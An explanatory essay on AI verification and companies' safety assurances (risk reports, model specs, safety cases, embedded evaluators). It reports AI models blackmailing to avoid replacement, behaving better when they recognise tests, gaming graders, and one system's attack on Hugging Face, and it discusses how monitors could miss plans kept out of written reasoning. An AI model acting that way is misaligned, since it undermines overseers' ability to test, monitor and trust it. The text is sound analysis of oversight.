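A robot can't wait 24 days before acting, but the difficult proof can be done in advance. The tank's proof is done only once, and the gatekeeper then only has to check two inequalities a minute. For more complicated controllers, Ammann describes "neural certificates", mathematical objects that guarantee a property such as stability if they pass a check. They are hard to find but much easier to check, so AI can search for them without anyone having to trust the AI.

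In mathematics, however, people had already settled what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in an existing public library. For the classification, Cureton and colleagues gave the agents an initial blueprint based on the published proof. Agents have also formalised many definitions, as in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Mathematicians had spent years making those definitions precise, and no comparable reference work defines what counts as harming a patient.

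Making proofs easier to produce should still improve specifications. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed a different route or a repair, and a similar effort to formalise a hospital's code would probably reveal undefined terms and conflicting rules. Checking a specification against thousands of scenarios also becomes practical. An AI could easily have suggested the fire at night that Dennis and Fisher's smart home failed to handle.

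Several projects plan to use AI in this way. *Formal Raising* would have a language model draft properties from policy documents, software check them for contradictions and human experts decide whether to approve them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree, which is a good way to show people what they are choosing between. But an expert who receives ten thousand drafted properties may approve them without reading them all, and a contradiction checker won't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong.

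Ammann expects the same shift, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is therefore also funding work on how people can audit specifications and how those affected can have a say in them. She lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A proof checker that catches an untrustworthy AI's faulty proofs would still miss a loophole the AI had written into the specification.

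World models benefit least. For fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model agree with one another, but checking whether the disease spreads as predicted would still require data. One ARIA team modelling pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. AI can help to collect such knowledge and turn it into equations, but the knowledge has to come from people or measurements. If the inflow to the tank could reach 0.4 metres a minute, an AI could correct the proof in seconds, but only after somebody had measured the inflow and found that the old limit was wrong.

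## What do AI companies' safety assurances promise now, and what backs them?

While researchers look for ways to prove that an AI is safe, the companies that build the most capable systems already have to give the public some assurance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three publish safety frameworks, which set out how the company will handle serious risks, and test reports on particular models, often called system cards. Anthropic also publishes reports on whether its systems could cause a catastrophe. In these documents, the companies mostly estimate how large a risk is and commit to following certain procedures. They make almost no guarantee claims.

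### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk estimates are the easiest to follow over time. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its AI models. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its position inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, summarised the report's conclusion as a risk that was "very low but not negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

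Estimates should change with the evidence, so the change is a reason to take the ratings more seriously, though not a comforting one. But such ratings are hard to refute, because five years without a catastrophe are almost as likely at a yearly risk of one in a thousand as at one in a million.

OpenAI's main public document of this kind in 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, consists largely of commitments. OpenAI (2026) presented it in May as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use. It also includes the disclaimer "We expect our approach will continue to evolve". In the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises to review a safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain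 dangerous levels of capability.

The table sorts some of these statements by what would show that they were false or broken.

| Company | Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | catastrophic risk from misalignment is "low" | estimate | a catastrophe, or a serious fault in the reasoning |
| Anthropic | AI speeds up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | estimate | a measurement of 2 or more |
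| OpenAI | it assesses and reduces severe risks from the models its framework covers | commitment | a release without the assessment |
| Google DeepMind | it reviews a safety case before certain releases | commitment | a release without the review |
| Anthropic | Claude should never help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties | instruction to the model | nothing, because it describes what Claude ought to do |

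Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a commitment more easily than whether a risk is low, provided the company lets them see enough. But the company can also rewrite its commitments. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared three companies' frameworks and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient. It also noted that the companies may update the frameworks as their understanding improves. That is sensible for a young technology, but it allows a company to change the conditions under which it promised to stop.

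### Written codes and what models do with them

The last row of the table comes from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Most of it explains values and leaves Claude to apply them, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses that build on its models, and ranks those above the user's instructions. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, but no theorem prover checks an answer against them before the user sees it.

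The word "never" in a constitution therefore works like the obligations in the Rensselaer group's imaginary hospital, except that the group assumed compliance and the company hopes it has achieved it through training. OpenAI has acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Researchers can at least measure how far models depart from their developers' published guidelines. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues took more than 100 statements from companies' guidelines, generated questions to test each one, and put them to 16 models from six developers. Models, including the developers' own, then judged the answers. This is a lenient standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy that company's judge, yet the study found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

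Some of the trouble lies in the codes themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. They put these to twelve leading models and found over 70,000 cases in which the answers diverged significantly. They also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. Frequent violations by all five models were 5 to 13 times as likely in cases with strong disagreement as in other cases. The three models used to judge compliance agreed only moderately, which suggests that parts of the Spec had no clear meaning.

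Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. Training can move a model away from a code as well as towards it. The evaluation group Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

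Some prohibitions have a second safeguard. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs meant to block help with biological weapons. Like Arkin's governor, they can stop an output whatever the model has learned. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not been running on conversations with contractors, which The Next Web's headline puts at 133 million. They could not block anything in conversations they never checked, so the fourth condition for a guarantee went unmet for eleven months, even at a company that takes the danger seriously.

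### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the Bristol robots, language models can sometimes tell a test from a real situation, which undermines the most common evidence for their safety.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. The researchers did not assign these conclusions, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

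*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides better evidence of cause and effect. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to read a short written code against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, and to reason about it before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is impressive evidence that a written code can change a model's behaviour, but the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model was aware of being tested and more common if it was not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

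A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't, and that it recognises 80% of them. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model always recognises real work as real, its rate in use is 10%, more than three times the test figure of 2.8%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 2.8% more precise. The formula for random samples in the earlier discussion of Delphi and the ethical Turing test doesn't help either, because it assumes that the machine treats a test case like any other.

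### A safety case in four claims

A single test score is weak evidence of safety, so companies have begun to combine different kinds of evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

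The assessment that Apollo Research has begun planning with OpenAI shows what one could look like. The question is whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement. We can lay them out under a main claim that the models are not subverting their developers' control:

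| Supporting claim | Evidence that bears on it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| training did not encourage subversion | training data, and records of changes during training | a reward encouraged it without anyone noticing |
| strong tests do not bring it out | results of evaluations and of deliberate attempts to provoke it | the model recognised the tests |
| models have not attempted it in internal use | monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | the monitors missed it |
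| the reasoning behind it would be detectable | the model's written reasoning, and experiments on it | the model can plan without writing the plan down |

The argument is that a model is probably not subverting control if it had no incentive to, never did so when provoked or at work, and could not have hidden it. Unlike the proof for the hospital robots, this argument could have true premises and a false conclusion. Its strength is that its premises can fail in different ways, so one mistake should not defeat the whole argument.

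However, the fourth claim supports the second and third, because a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected an attempt. If it has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would miss both of two attempts only 1% of the time, so a lack of alarms makes even two attempts unlikely. If it has only a 10% chance of catching each one, it would still have a 5% chance of missing all of 28 attempts. And if the model has learned to keep a certain kind of plan out of its written reasoning, the misses are no longer independent, and a lack of alarms may not be evidence of safety at all.

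A real case can also have a sound conclusion but poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Important evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

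This was a much better check than most machine ethics claims received, because someone outside the project read the argument, found an error in the data and published the finding. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the separate report on sabotage by the same model. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in some places.

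### What outside assessors may see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

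In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, to help close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms differ in ways that affect how much a favourable report would be worth. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives details of METR's terms at Anthropic.

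| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | six people | six people for four months | six weeks from early December |
| Access | internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | a handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
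| Publication | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | two reports | Transluce has editorial control of its report |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
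| Further limits | | nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce is taking no payment and will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At OpenAI, METR will focus on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

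OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the agreements' narrow scope and pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

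Her point about blind spots is a good one. An assessor with a list of permitted documents can check the claims a company has thought to make. But the failures in earlier ethical machines, such as the house that would not evacuate, mostly involved things nobody had thought to make a claim about.

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's safety argument is weak, because readers may be relying on that argument in the meantime.

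### Twice as fast, or nearly

In its first assessment from this period, which ran from August to late October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had written in the public version of its August risk report that the increase was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

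The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could hardly tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold. This mattered because Anthropic used the threshold as an early warning for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

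By October 2026, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers had to rely on METR's judgement, in its own words, "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

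That argument is reasonable up to a point, since Anthropic says it wants the industry to slow down. It also means that the public now has to trust METR, an evaluator to which Anthropic gave access, instead of Anthropic itself. This is an improvement, because METR has a reputation to lose and has already disagreed with Anthropic in public, but it provides much weaker assurance than a proof that anyone can check.

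### Safety claims in court

Some assurances now carry legal risk. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

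The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

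The dispute over the VIPER chip in 1991 also concerned whether a safety claim was a misrepresentation, but it ended before a judge could rule. The new cases may go further, and if they do, courts will examine what companies tell customers more than what they write in their risk reports. A parent who reads that a product is safe for teenagers doesn't also read a framework on catastrophic risk, and would find little there about how a chatbot should treat an unhappy fifteen-year-old.

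Lawsuits could make companies more careful about what they claim, or persuade them to publish less. If a regulator punished only the companies that disclose their mistakes, companies would soon disclose fewer of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic did not have to disclose some of what it put in its August report. He found parts of it "rather alarming" and was grateful to have them.

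### A billion users

AI companies' products differ from the prototypes of machine ethics in several respects. The consequence engine was never used outside the laboratory, and no patient relied on MedEthEx, whereas OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them sent one message a week, and one answer in ten million were seriously harmful, there would be 120 such answers every week. Some of the people affected would complain and a few would sue, so a company's assumptions may be challenged within hours, while those in machine ethics could go unchallenged for a decade.

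The companies can also repair a fault within days and measure the result on real conversations, which the builders of a care robot with no patients could not do. But the companies have more trouble finding the cause of a fault. When the smart home decided against evacuation, Dennis and Fisher could trace this to the negative value of a light bulb. Nobody can point to the line in a language model that produced a bad answer, and retraining the model may change other answers too.

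Wide use does not reveal everything either, because users see released models and some of the gravest incidents have happened inside companies. Apollo believes that the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much too early in development for final testing to have caught it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, asked which models and what period those runs covered, how a model had attempted to obtain funds, and whether the company could now affirm that there had been no other incidents.
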